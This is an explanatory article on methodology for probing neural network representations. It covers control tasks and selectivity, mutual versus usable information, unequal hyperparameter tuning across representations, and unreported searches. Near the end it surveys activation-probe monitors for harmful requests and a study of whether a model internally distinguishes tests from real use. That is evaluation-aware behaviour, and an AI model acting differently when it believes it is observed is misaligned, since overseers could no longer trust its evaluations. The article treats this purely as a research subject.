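Control tasks rest on the assumption that a representation encodes nothing about random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* with the 2019 language model GPT-2. They trained probes to predict random word tags from the trained model and from a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. With the reset copy, the score fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, so the scores did not depend only on the probe.

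They also tested a method with no separate probe, which places learned vectors before the text to steer the language model into naming the tag itself. On random tags its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Measured by selectivity on the trained model, this method was the worst of the three, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear probe. On the reset model it was the best, because it learned almost nothing about the real tags, while the probe with hidden layers still got 47.9% of them right. The two checks therefore give opposite rankings for this method, although the linear probe does better than the one with hidden layers on both.

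A representation probably helps with random tags by making words easy to tell apart. An untrained network can also help more than a trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, accuracy on random tags was about 95.5% for the untrained network and 92.8% for ELMo's first layer. Their untrained network started from ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything, including the word vectors. In both experiments, a selectivity score depends on both the probe and the representation.

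*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which tracked probes throughout a language model's training, found some odd selectivity scores for this reason. For two properties of a word's place in a sentence's structure, selectivity was negative because a linear probe could read word identity more easily than the real labels. For properties of word sequences, the researchers used different sequences in the training and test sets, so memorised labels were useless on the test set. The control probe scored below zero on the measure they used, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

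Some researchers shuffle labels across individual examples instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes that sorted examples into three classes averaged 33.2% after such a shuffle. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled sequences of labels stayed within 0.003 of the baseline over ten shuffles and three model seeds. These results rule out some errors in the evaluation, such as test labels leaking into training. They don't show how much the probe can memorise, because when each example's label is drawn separately, memorising the training labels doesn't help the probe predict new ones, and even an enormous probe would score about a third on three shuffled classes.

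A useful control therefore has to let the probe use the shortcut the researcher is worried about. For part-of-speech tags, that shortcut is word identity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, argues that word-based control tasks don't suit labels that don't depend on word identity.

### When a control probe inherits its penalty

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built controls for a different shortcut, a token's position in the text. They studied two language models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the model's activations into a second run that had to answer immediately, and labelled the activations "recovering" if that run answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label on 25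 tasks, with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers used nested cross-validation to choose each probe's penalty from eight values.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by decoding the position. One of the study's two controls gives each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. Mean selectivity, here a difference in AUROC, was 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen with random position labels, and 0.284 and 0.263 with shuffled labels.

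Each control probe used the penalty that the search had chosen for the real probe. Let A(α) be the true score of the real probe with penalty α, and C(α) that of the control probe. If α* is the penalty chosen for the real task and α′ is the best one for the control task, the two ways of computing selectivity are:

Inherited penalty: A(α*) − C(α*)

Separate penalties: A(α*) − C(α′)

C(α′) is at least as high as C(α*), so apart from noise, reusing the real task's penalty for the control task can only raise selectivity or leave it unchanged. The increase could matter when the two tasks need different penalties. For example, a strong penalty might suit the real task, because a few directions in the activations carry most of the signal, but keep the control probe from fitting the many small differences it needs for memorising. If a weaker penalty would raise the control score from 0.60 to 0.70,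 selectivity would fall from 0.24 to 0.14.

Either calculation can be right, depending on the question. Selectivity calculated with the same penalty for both tasks measures how much the chosen probe can memorise, which was Hewitt and Liang's purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether tuning produced the result needs separate penalties, so that selectivity compares the best result the search found on real labels with the best it could have found through the shortcut. A fair test with shuffled labels repeats the whole search for the same reason.

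Tuning the control probes is unlikely to change Mehrafarin and Konstas's overall finding. With shuffled labels, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.552 for LLaMA and 0.532 for Qwen, and they would have to gain more than 0.25 to match the probes trained on the real labels. The results for individual tasks are less secure. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's selectivity was only 0.042 with shuffled labels and −0.021 with random position labels.

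Control probes can inherit other settings too. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) stopped each control probe after as many training steps as the real probe had needed. A probe may need longer to memorise random tags than to learn real ones, so this could also raise selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that early stopping made little difference for parts of speech, which suggests that the effect was small in that case.

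### The argument for tuning as much as possible

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole idea of holding a probe back. They argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the average number of bits by which a representation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

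I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains with it. Calculating H(Y|X) requires the true probabilities p(y|x), which nobody knows. A probe offers approximate probabilities q(y|x) instead, and its expected cross-entropy on fresh data has two parts:

E[−log₂ q(Y|X)] = E[−log₂ p(Y|X)] + E[log₂ (p(Y|X) / q(Y|X))]

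The first part equals H(Y|X). The second is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the number of bits wasted by using q in place of p. It can't be negative, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. For any x, the average of log₂(q/p) under p is therefore at most log₂ Σ p·(q/p) = log₂ Σ q, and since the probe's probabilities add up to one, this is zero. Subtracting both sides of the equation from H(Y) gives:

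H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(Y|X)] = I(Y;X) − E[KL] ≤ I(Y;X)

A researcher can estimate the left side, which never exceeds the mutual information. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(Y) at 3.61 bits per word. Their best probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A badly tuned probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also correct but less useful. Better tuning therefore improves the estimate by bringing it closer to the true value from below.

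The argument holds only if the cross-entropy is measured on data that was not used to train or tune the probe. A probe that has memorised its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, so the same formula would give nearly all of H(Y) even if the representation were pure noise. The lowest of many validation losses is also too favourable, for the same reasons as any best score. Pimentel and colleagues avoided both problems by training 50 probes with randomly chosen settings for each estimate, keeping the one with the lowest validation loss and measuring its loss on a test set.

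The bound can also be far too low. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes to predict the answers to four-option questions from the activations of five vision-language models. All five probes beat their control probes by more than 25 percentage points in accuracy. Yet the estimated lower bound was zero for three of the models, because the probe's cross-entropy was higher than H(Y). This can happen when a probe is often right but overconfident.

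Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so a search for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But people memorise a great deal when they learn a language, and it is not obvious why a probe shouldn't memorise too.

Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer often misclassified names ending in "s", such as "Systems", as plurals. They suggested that a powerful probe may combine features in ways that misrepresent the network. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more powerful probes made fewer errors overall, so using them reduces the risk of misreading the network.

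### Raw text and the limits of mutual information

A representation can't contain more information than the text it came from, which is a problem for this argument. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, under which no calculation on data can increase their mutual information with anything else. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's representations of a whole sentence carry exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. They assume only that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, so that one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors.

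The same reasoning covers an untrained network, provided that it also gives different sentences different representations. If "informative" means mutual information, a researcher therefore knows before training any probe that the trained and untrained networks are equally informative. A perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion. They suggest that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information, but they do not attempt it.

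Their experiments show how much this matters in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, and called the difference in estimated information the gain. The true gain can't be negative, since BERT's vectors also reveal the word. But the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The estimate is a difference between two lower bounds, and a probe's error affects each of them:

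estimated gain = true gain − (error of the BERT probe) + (error of the fastText probe)

Here the errors are KL divergences. Tuning only the BERT probe reduces that probe's error and raises the estimated gain, possibly above its true value. More tuning makes a single estimate more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make the difference between two estimates more accurate.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equations to defend the original distinction. A probe's cross-entropy equals H(Y) − I(Y;X) + E[KL], so a low loss can come from a representation with much information about the labels or from a probe that fits well. They also derived that selectivity, measured in cross-entropy, and information gain have nearly the same error as guides for choosing a probe. The derivation assumes that random labels are independent of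 the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's random tags aren't, because the word determines the tag and the representation usually reveals the word.

They then trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish. The two criteria supported similar rules of thumb. For example, a little weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than probes with no hidden layer. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the criteria "highly agree", and Belinkov describes them as almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

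However, the rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz compared these with the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, but those were also low, between 0.06 and 0.18. Two researchers who searched the same probe settings, one by selectivity and one by information gain, could easily choose different probes.

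### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits the idea of extraction better. They start from encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else learns almost nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

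I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with the representation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without the representation. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, a calculation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the calculation only makes existing information easier to use. A network's representation can therefore contain more usable information about Y than the raw text does, even though it can't have more mutual information with Y.

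Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues, concluding that estimating mutual information "is not the goal of probing". They treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and say researchers should choose it for reasons independent of the results. Researchers who search over architectures instead choose the family based on the results.

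Under this definition, some settings change what a researcher measures, while others only affect how well they measure it. The layer and the pooling rule change X. The number and width of hidden layers and any limit on the size of the weights change V. The learning rate and the seed only affect how close training comes to the best probe in V, so tuning them on separate validation data is harmless for this purpose.

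Suppose a search covers K probe families, each able to ignore its input and predict any fixed set of probabilities. H_V(Y) then equals H(Y) for every family, so the family with the lowest H_V(Y|X) has the most usable information. That maximum equals the usable information for the union of all K families. The best result of a search over architectures therefore measures what the whole set of families can extract. A researcher who presents it as information that a simple probe could read overstates the result.

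Larger families also make the estimate less reliable. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between usable information estimated from a sample and its true value. The limit depends partly on the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. A control task tests something similar, except that each word keeps the same random tag, so a probe can carry what it learns over to new sentences.

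Restricting the probe family doesn't stop a probe from using word identity. If a linear probe can recognise words and map each one to its usual tag, that counts as usable information for linear probes. Hewitt and colleagues address this by conditioning on the word. They train one probe on the word's context-free vector alone and another on that vector together with the representation, then take the difference between their results, so that the representation gets credit only for what it adds to the word vector.

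For parts of speech in ELMo, the usual method of comparing separate probes gave the first layer 0.20 bits more than the context-free vector and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditioning on that vector raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead over the second therefore shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of it came from information that the word alone already provided. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, so differences in probe architecture did not affect the comparison.

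Whether a search overstates how informative a representation is depends on what "informative" means. However long the search, an estimate on fresh data can't be too high on average if it measures mutual information, or usable information for a probe family chosen in advance. But a search can overstate how easy the information is to extract and how much of the task the network had already done. In Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, replacing the linear probe with one that had a hidden layer raised accuracy from 96.3% to 97.1% on the same representation, while selectivity fell from 20.6 points to 1.6.

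## How unequal tuning changes comparisons between representations

Researchers often probe two representations to find out which one makes a property easier to read. The answer can be wrong even if every score is accurate. Suppose a probe on representation A is 80% accurate with default settings and 84% accurate after tuning. A probe on representation B is 81% accurate with default settings and 85% accurate after tuning. B is ahead by a point as long as the researcher treats both alike, but tuning only one probe changes the picture:

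| Probes the researcher tunes | A | B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 81 | B leads by 1 |
| Both | 84 | 85 | B leads by 1 |
| Only A's | 84 | 81 | A leads by 3 |
| Only B's | 80 | 85 | B leads by 5 |

If s is a representation's score with default settings and g is what it gains from tuning, the reported gap between A and B is:

(s_A − s_B) + (g_A − g_B)

Even if all four scores came from a million fresh test examples, A would still appear to lead by three points when only its probe was tuned.

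Partial tuning has a similar effect. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the true accuracies of each one's possible settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researcher tries 30 settings for A and three for B, and correctly picks the best setting tried for each, A will lead by 2.4 points on average. Unlike a lead from selection bias, this one will persist on new data, because A's chosen setting really is better than B's.

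### How the imbalance arises

Unequal tuning often occurs when researchers tune their new method carefully but run the older method on copied settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to AI systems that learn from rewards, warns that such a comparison measures tuning effort as much as the quality of the algorithm.

Copying the older method's published score is riskier still. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audited 152 papers about networks trained on satellite and aerial images. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report in *geo-eval-harness* that the audit found 47 cases where papers gave scores at least five points apart for the same model, benchmark and protocol, including 18 where the difference was at least ten points. A new method could beat a copied score by five points without being any better. The audit recommends that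 researchers rerun models in shared software and label any copied numbers as copied.

Unequal access to the test data can also change a ranking. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared tuning on validation data with tuning on the test set for 40 models. Tuning on the test set changed the ranking of 18 of them.

Comparisons between layers and tasks can go wrong in the same way. A researcher might choose a penalty and learning rate at layer 16 and then use them for all 32 layers, which favours layer 16 and any layers with similar activations. Differences between layers are often so small that a new random seed can change their order, so even a slight advantage can matter. The earlier search for a tense probe ended at 88% with a hidden layer after six runs. If the researcher then tried a second task, subject number, and stopped after one run at 85% with a linear probe, the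 finished table would suggest that the network represents tense better, though five more runs on subject number might have reversed the result.

### How far rankings move

Lehmann and colleagues built software that runs every model through the same evaluation steps, and used it to rank 100 models on six image-classification datasets. Two of the models were simple baselines with no pretraining. They trained a linear probe for each model and also used a nearest-neighbour probe, which labels an image by a vote among the five training images with the most similar representations.

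The linear probes scored 15.3 points higher on average than the nearest-neighbour probes, and they ranked the models differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.60, which means that, apart from ties, about one pair of models in five was in the opposite order. Panopticon's average rank was 5.9 with nearest neighbours and 13.1 with linear probes, while SwinV2-L's went from 32.8 to 15.8. Seven models were in the top ten under both probes.

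Tuning may explain part of the difference. Lehmann and colleagues tuned each linear probe's penalty over 40 values but always used five neighbours in the nearest-neighbour probe.

The best penalty also varied widely between models. In a separate test of five models on five datasets, the median best value of C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty, was about 0.006 for one model and 2.5 for another, a factor of 400. Using scikit-learn's default of C = 1 for every model lowered scores by 1.6 points on average and 7.8 points at most. The five leading models in the main linear comparison had mean scores within 1.2 points of each other, so a default penalty could easily change their order. That order is uncertain anyway, because among the ten best models, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of comparisons on single datasets.

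Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, found more stable rankings among networks that process DNA. Their benchmark covers 40 models and 100 tasks. On 11 of the models and 13 of the tasks, they replaced linear probes with probes that had a hidden layer of 256 units. The two rankings by average score had a correlation of 0.973. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the five best models remained the five best. Rankings on individual tasks were less consistent, with a median correlation of 0.855. The correlation was 0.391 for one task and slightly negative for another, on which all the models had similar scores.

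They also ranked the 11 models at five values of C from 0.01 to 100. The table shows the correlation between the rankings for each pair of values.

| Labelled data for the probe | Mean rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| 10-shot | 0.805 | 0.582 |
| All | 0.766 | 0.436 |

Ledneva and colleagues conclude that typical choices of C leave the rankings stable, because only extreme values change them much. In the 10-shot test, values of C that differed by a factor of ten gave correlations of at least 0.90.

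This is good evidence that a modest change in a shared penalty won't overturn the rankings, but it doesn't show that one penalty is fair to every model. With all the data, LucaOne's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614 depending on C, while GenomeOcean-500M's stayed between 0.523 and 0.537. LucaOne came third in the comparison of linear probes with hidden-layer ones, behind two GENERator models. If each model used its best value of C, LucaOne would score 0.614 and the GENERator models 0.603 and 0.583. Picking the best of five reported scores slightly inflates each model's result, but LucaOne clearly has more to gain from tuning than its rivals.

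Tuning the penalty doesn't make every ranking reliable. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 networks by how well probes on them classified blood-cell images from one source, then compared that ranking with those on images from other sources. For the source that differed most, the correlation between rankings was only 0.13 to 0.38 for every linear probe tested, across values of the penalty setting C from 0.0001 to 100. Rankings based on nearby examples carried over better on average.

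### Seizure detection and the weak baseline

The largest gain reported in these studies had little to do with better representations. Dani and Liebe took two networks pretrained on brain recordings, BIOT and CBraMod, and further trained the last part of each on unlabelled recordings. They reported that a probe then detected seizures much better, with AUROC (on a 0–100 scale) rising by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod.

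Johny and Sankoorikal ran the published code and found that, by default, it adapted a network with random weights but compared it with the pretrained network. When they started the adaptation from the pretrained weights, the gain for BIOT disappeared. With a probe on the network's normal output, the change was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6). This was a mistake in setting up the networks, and tuning the probe would not have fixed it.

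For CBraMod, a gain of 8.7 points remained, which came from how the probe was set up. The code trained the probe on the output of an extra layer that CBraMod uses to reconstruct its input, with dropout still on. This lowered the scores of both versions of the network, but it affected the adapted version less because adaptation had also retrained the extra layer. Using the normal output with dropout off raised the unadapted network's score from 65.4 to 92.0 and cut the gain to 0.01 points. That score is higher than the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe had reported after adaptation.

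Johny and Sankoorikal then tested both networks on more patients and a second dataset, Siena. They first trained the probe with a fixed learning rate and ten passes through the data. BIOT again seemed to benefit from adaptation, so they tuned the probes on the adapted and unadapted networks over identical grids. The table shows BIOT's gain from adaptation, in AUROC points, for linear probes on unscaled features.

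| Data | Fixed recipe | 16 settings, up to 200 passes | 30 settings, up to 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, five patient groupings | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered signal | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Original patients, BIOT's own input scaling | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

On Siena, the larger search raised the unadapted network's score from 51.3 to 73.6, a gain of 22 points. It raised the adapted network's score by about 15 points, to roughly 75. If the researchers had tuned only the adapted network's probe, adaptation would have appeared to add 24 points.

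Comparisons between badly trained probes can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Under the fixed recipe, the adapted network scored 41.9 and the unadapted one 33.1, a gain of 8.8 points, but both probes did worse than chance. After tuning, both scored above 72.

A control experiment also suggests that much of BIOT's gain on Siena came from making the probe easier to train. When Johny and Sankoorikal adapted BIOT on random noise instead of brain recordings, the gain under the fixed recipe was still 7.6 points, compared with 9.2 for real recordings. Adaptation might still help a little. In 12 of 18 tuned comparisons, the results supported a difference of less than three points in either direction, and the other six were inconclusive.

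Too little tuning can therefore understate how good a representation is, while heavy tuning can overstate it. If multiplying every activation by a constant is enough to fix a low score, the score shows that the recipe was unsuitable, and little about what the network has computed. This undermines the defense of a fixed recipe on the grounds that a good representation should be easy to use.

### What equal tuning could mean

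*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines fairness as giving every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which need not mean identical hyperparameters. *On the data requirements of probing* suggests a stricter rule. It describes a probing setup as a task, an encoder (the network that produces the representation) and a probe, and notes that two setups being compared usually differ only in the encoder or only in the probe. Tuning a separate probe for each encoder changes both at once. The comparison can still be useful, but it then compares the best results of two searches, so the searches have to be matched in some way. Researchers could give each representation the same setting, the same menu of settings, the same number of trials or the same amount of computing.

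The simplest rule is to use **the same setting** for every representation, but this can strongly favour one scale of activations. Suppose two representations are identical except that every number in one is k times larger. A probe on the larger one can make the same predictions with weights k times smaller. The usual penalty depends on the squared size of the weights, so it is k² times smaller. The same C therefore restrains the probe on the smaller representation k² times as much. If scale were the only difference between Lehmann and colleagues' two models, a 20-fold difference would explain why their best values of C were 400 times apart.

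A fixed learning rate causes a similar problem. Adam, a popular training algorithm, typically changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, regardless of the size of the activations. If one representation's activations are c times larger, the same step therefore changes the probe's raw outputs about c times as much. In Johny and Sankoorikal's study, activations from a randomly initialised BIOT were 3.5 to 11 times larger than those from the pretrained one. With a fixed learning rate and ten passes over the training data, the probe on the pretrained network often did best on its last pass, which suggests it needed more training.

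The table shows the effect on Dani and Liebe's original patients.

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | Random BIOT | Random network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, raw features | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| Fixed recipe, standardised features | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

Standardising the features, which removes differences in scale, cut the random network's lead by almost three quarters. The remaining lead may be due more to the patients than to the networks, since this test set contained only two people. Across five other groupings of patients, the random network led by an average of 2.0 points even under the fixed recipe with raw features, and the uncertainty was large enough that either network could be better.

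Tuning each representation separately over the same list of settings avoids much of this problem, provided that the list suits them all. For Lehmann and colleagues' two models, the typical best values of C were 2.5 and 0.006. A grid from 0.1 to 100 would cover the first value but not the second, so the second model's search would probably end at 0.1, the edge of the grid. Lehmann and colleagues reduced this risk in their main comparison by using a range from 0.000001 to 10,000.

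When a search selects a setting at the edge of its grid, a better one may lie outside it. Johny and Sankoorikal's larger search combined six learning rates with five strengths of weight decay, and 864 of the 1,010 selected probes (86%) had a setting on an edge. That share overstates the problem, because 18 of the 30 combinations are on an edge, so random choices would put 60% there. Weight decay also can't go below zero, so nothing lies beyond that edge. The learning rates are more worrying, because the highest one, which the researchers had added after a smaller search, was selected 428 times, compared with about 168 expected from random choices.

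In a separate check, they fitted logistic regression with seven values of C, and 45 of the 120 selected probes used either the smallest or the largest value. Choosing values at random would give about 34. Of the 45, 39 had the strongest penalty available. All the fits had converged, so unfinished training was not the cause, but a wider grid might have produced different scores. Selecting values at the ends of the range biases a comparison only if it lowers one representation's score more than the other's. Checking this requires the counts for each representation, and preferably a wider grid.

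A shared tuning rule can also give networks different numbers of options. "Use the best layer" gives 12 options for a network with 12 layers and 48 for one with 48. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tried 25 settings for each of four kinds of probe on image networks. But the linear score in its main table is the higher of two results, one from a probe on the average of the image-patch vectors and one from a probe on a separate summary vector. That score is therefore the best of 50 settings, not 25. A network without a summary vector would have only 25 settings for the linear score.

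Researchers can run the same number of random trials, say 30, for each representation, even if the settings they search differ. This favours representations that work well with many settings. If 5% of the settings are good for A, 30 trials have a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are good for B, the chance is 26%. B may be just as informative as A and still score lower most of the time. A researcher who wants to know which representation is easier to use may consider that fair, but it doesn't show which would do better after a thorough search.

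Giving every representation the same computing time favours those whose probes train fastest. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has over five times as many weights as one on 768, so it usually takes longer to train, and fewer settings can be tried in the same time. The training algorithm also matters. Lehmann and colleagues compared Adam with L-BFGS, which needs no learning-rate search. L-BFGS took 1.4 minutes for 80 fits, while Adam took 72.5 minutes for 960 fits, because each value of C required 12 learning rates. Average test accuracy was almost the same, at 80.0% for L-BFGS and 79.7% for Adam. In 1.4 minutes, Adam would have finished only about 19 fits, fewer than two complete sets of learning rates.

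Systems given the same time limit may still run for different lengths of time. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that choose and tune machine-learning models automatically, and gave them the same time budget. Two of them treated the budget as a hard limit. The third, the researchers' own, only checked it in its main loop, so it could run past the limit. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually used alongside the budget.

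## How tuning effort goes missing from reported results

After the search for a tense probe described earlier, the researcher could truthfully write, "A probe with one hidden layer, trained on layer 14, predicts tense with 88% accuracy." But readers would not know about the other five runs. Without a description of the search, they can't estimate its selection bias or check whether two representations were treated equally. Such omissions are rarely deliberate. A paper normally describes the probe that produced the result, and the runs that led to it seem like unfinished work.

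Six recent papers on language models show how much of a hyperparameter search readers can reconstruct. Three present detectors. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to identify conversations that could lead to serious harm. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attached probes to a running language model to detect toxic prompts and classify sentiment.

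Two of the papers use probes to study the model itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model internally distinguishes tests from real use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models represent different kinds of truth in the same way. Wiryadi's study of insecure code has both aims.

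| Study | What the researchers searched | Data used to choose | Data behind the main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | 100 seeds per probe design; about 2,500 designs in an automated search | Validation sets, plus some long prompts in the automated search | Test sets |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Layer, six probe types, an unlisted grid of training settings | Synthetic training data for the layer, development sets for the probe type | Test sets |
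| Meyoyan and Del Corro | About 100 configurations per dataset | Validation sets | Test sets |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 80 layers for each of six kinds of training data | One benchmark | The same benchmark, then other datasets |
| Ying and colleagues | Layer, probe type, tokens, scaling, penalty | Transfer between five types of truth | The same kind of transfer, plus transfer to lying |
| Wiryadi | Layer, pooling, penalty | Cross-validation on training projects | Code from other projects, then real vulnerabilities |

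Readers can examine the searches in these six papers only because all six disclose a good deal. A paper that reported only one accuracy and one layer would give them much less to criticise.

### Runs that nobody reports

Many papers report only the winning setting. To see the search behind it, readers need to know how many settings were tried and, preferably, how widely their scores varied. Meyoyan and Del Corro report both, along with the range of each setting. On ToxicChat, a dataset of toxic and harmless prompts, their two simpler kinds of probe scored from about 0.2 to 0.9 on the area under the precision–recall curve, depending mostly on the learning rate. Their most complex kind stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90, so the winning scores alone would have hidden how much more the simpler probes depended on tuning.

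They chose configurations on validation data and held out the test set, so the length of the search is no reason to suspect inflated test scores. Consistent with this, their main table reports 95.39% on the sentiment dataset SST-2, although a different width for the probe's attention layers reached 95.44%. It is less clear how they divided the roughly 100 configurations among the three kinds of probe, which matters when comparing the probes.

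A published grid can be incomplete too. Suppose a researcher tries 200 settings, finds that only strong penalties work, and then runs a grid of 12 settings around the best one. A paper that lists only those 12 will look thorough. Only a log of every run would reveal the full search, although the code history or the total computing bill can give hints. McKenzie and colleagues put their bill at about $7,000, including failed experiments and debugging. Readers can infer that there were other runs, but not how many involved probes. They say they tuned each probe over a grid of reasonable values, but they list only the final values, not the grid.

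Kramár and colleagues automated their search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The figure of 2,500 probe designs comes from one large run. They say they typically started with a small run, checked its results on held-out measures, worked out why these lagged behind the measures being optimised, and then ran a larger search. The full search therefore covered more than 2,500 designs, and held-out results helped shape it, but the paper doesn't report the total.

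Preliminary runs can also determine what a study covers. Wiryadi trained probes on only four types of security weakness, all common in Python code, and mentions that probes for types found mostly in C and C++ scored at chance in early runs. Wiryadi gives no numbers for those runs, but even this brief remark gives readers a reason not to assume that the result extends to other programming languages.

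Tuning done in a pilot study is particularly easy to miss, because "we used layer 31" sounds like a decision made in advance. A reader would need to know which layers the pilot compared and whether its data reappeared in the final evaluation. McKenzie and colleagues report both. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on their synthetic training data, using an early version of the probe. Their published figure comes from a later comparison, in which layer 30 scored highest, and they explain the mismatch. It isn't a sign of inflation, because they evaluated the probes on different datasets, and keeping layer 31 instead of switching to layer 30 would if anything lower the score.

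### Layers and seeds that don't count as choices

Researchers often leave the layer and the seed out of the count of settings they tried, because they treat the layer as a fact about the experiment and the seed as a technicality. Plotting the scores for all layers would show how the chosen layer compares with the others. For seeds, readers need to know how many were used and whether the reported result is the average or the best. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with three seeds and reported averages, while Kramár and colleagues reported the best of 100. Both practices are legitimate, but the results are not directly comparable.

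"Best of 100 seeds" is still ambiguous unless the paper says which data was used to choose the best seed. Kramár and colleagues chose by validation loss, but also published the results of choosing by test loss. Across ten probe designs, choosing by test loss would have lowered the reported loss by 0.014 on average. For one design, it would have halved the loss from 0.045 to 0.022.

Their error bars also account for the choice of seed. They repeatedly drew new sets of 100 simulated seeds based on the real ones, picked the winner again by validation loss, and recorded how much its test loss varied. They compared whole designs with a similar resampling test. The probe they selected for further experiments beat an ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the best AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. These figures account for luck in choosing seeds, but not for luck in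 inventing the designs.

Kramár and colleagues believe that lucky seeds also produced much of the automated search's large early improvement. They evaluated the resulting designs again on test data, so the paper reports that the designs improved less than the search had suggested. They reduced the effect of lucky seeds by scoring each design with several seeds.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

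Readers can check for overlap only if a paper names the dataset used for each choice, including the threshold and the final pick among several good probes. The word "validation" alone doesn't show which data was used for which choice.

Nguyen and colleagues give most of this information. They trained 480 probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 80 layers and six kinds of training data. For each kind, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) where the task is to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. They used the same benchmark to set the classification threshold and to compute the headline AUROCs, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. Each of these six AUROCs is therefore the highest of 80, measured on the data used to choose the layer.

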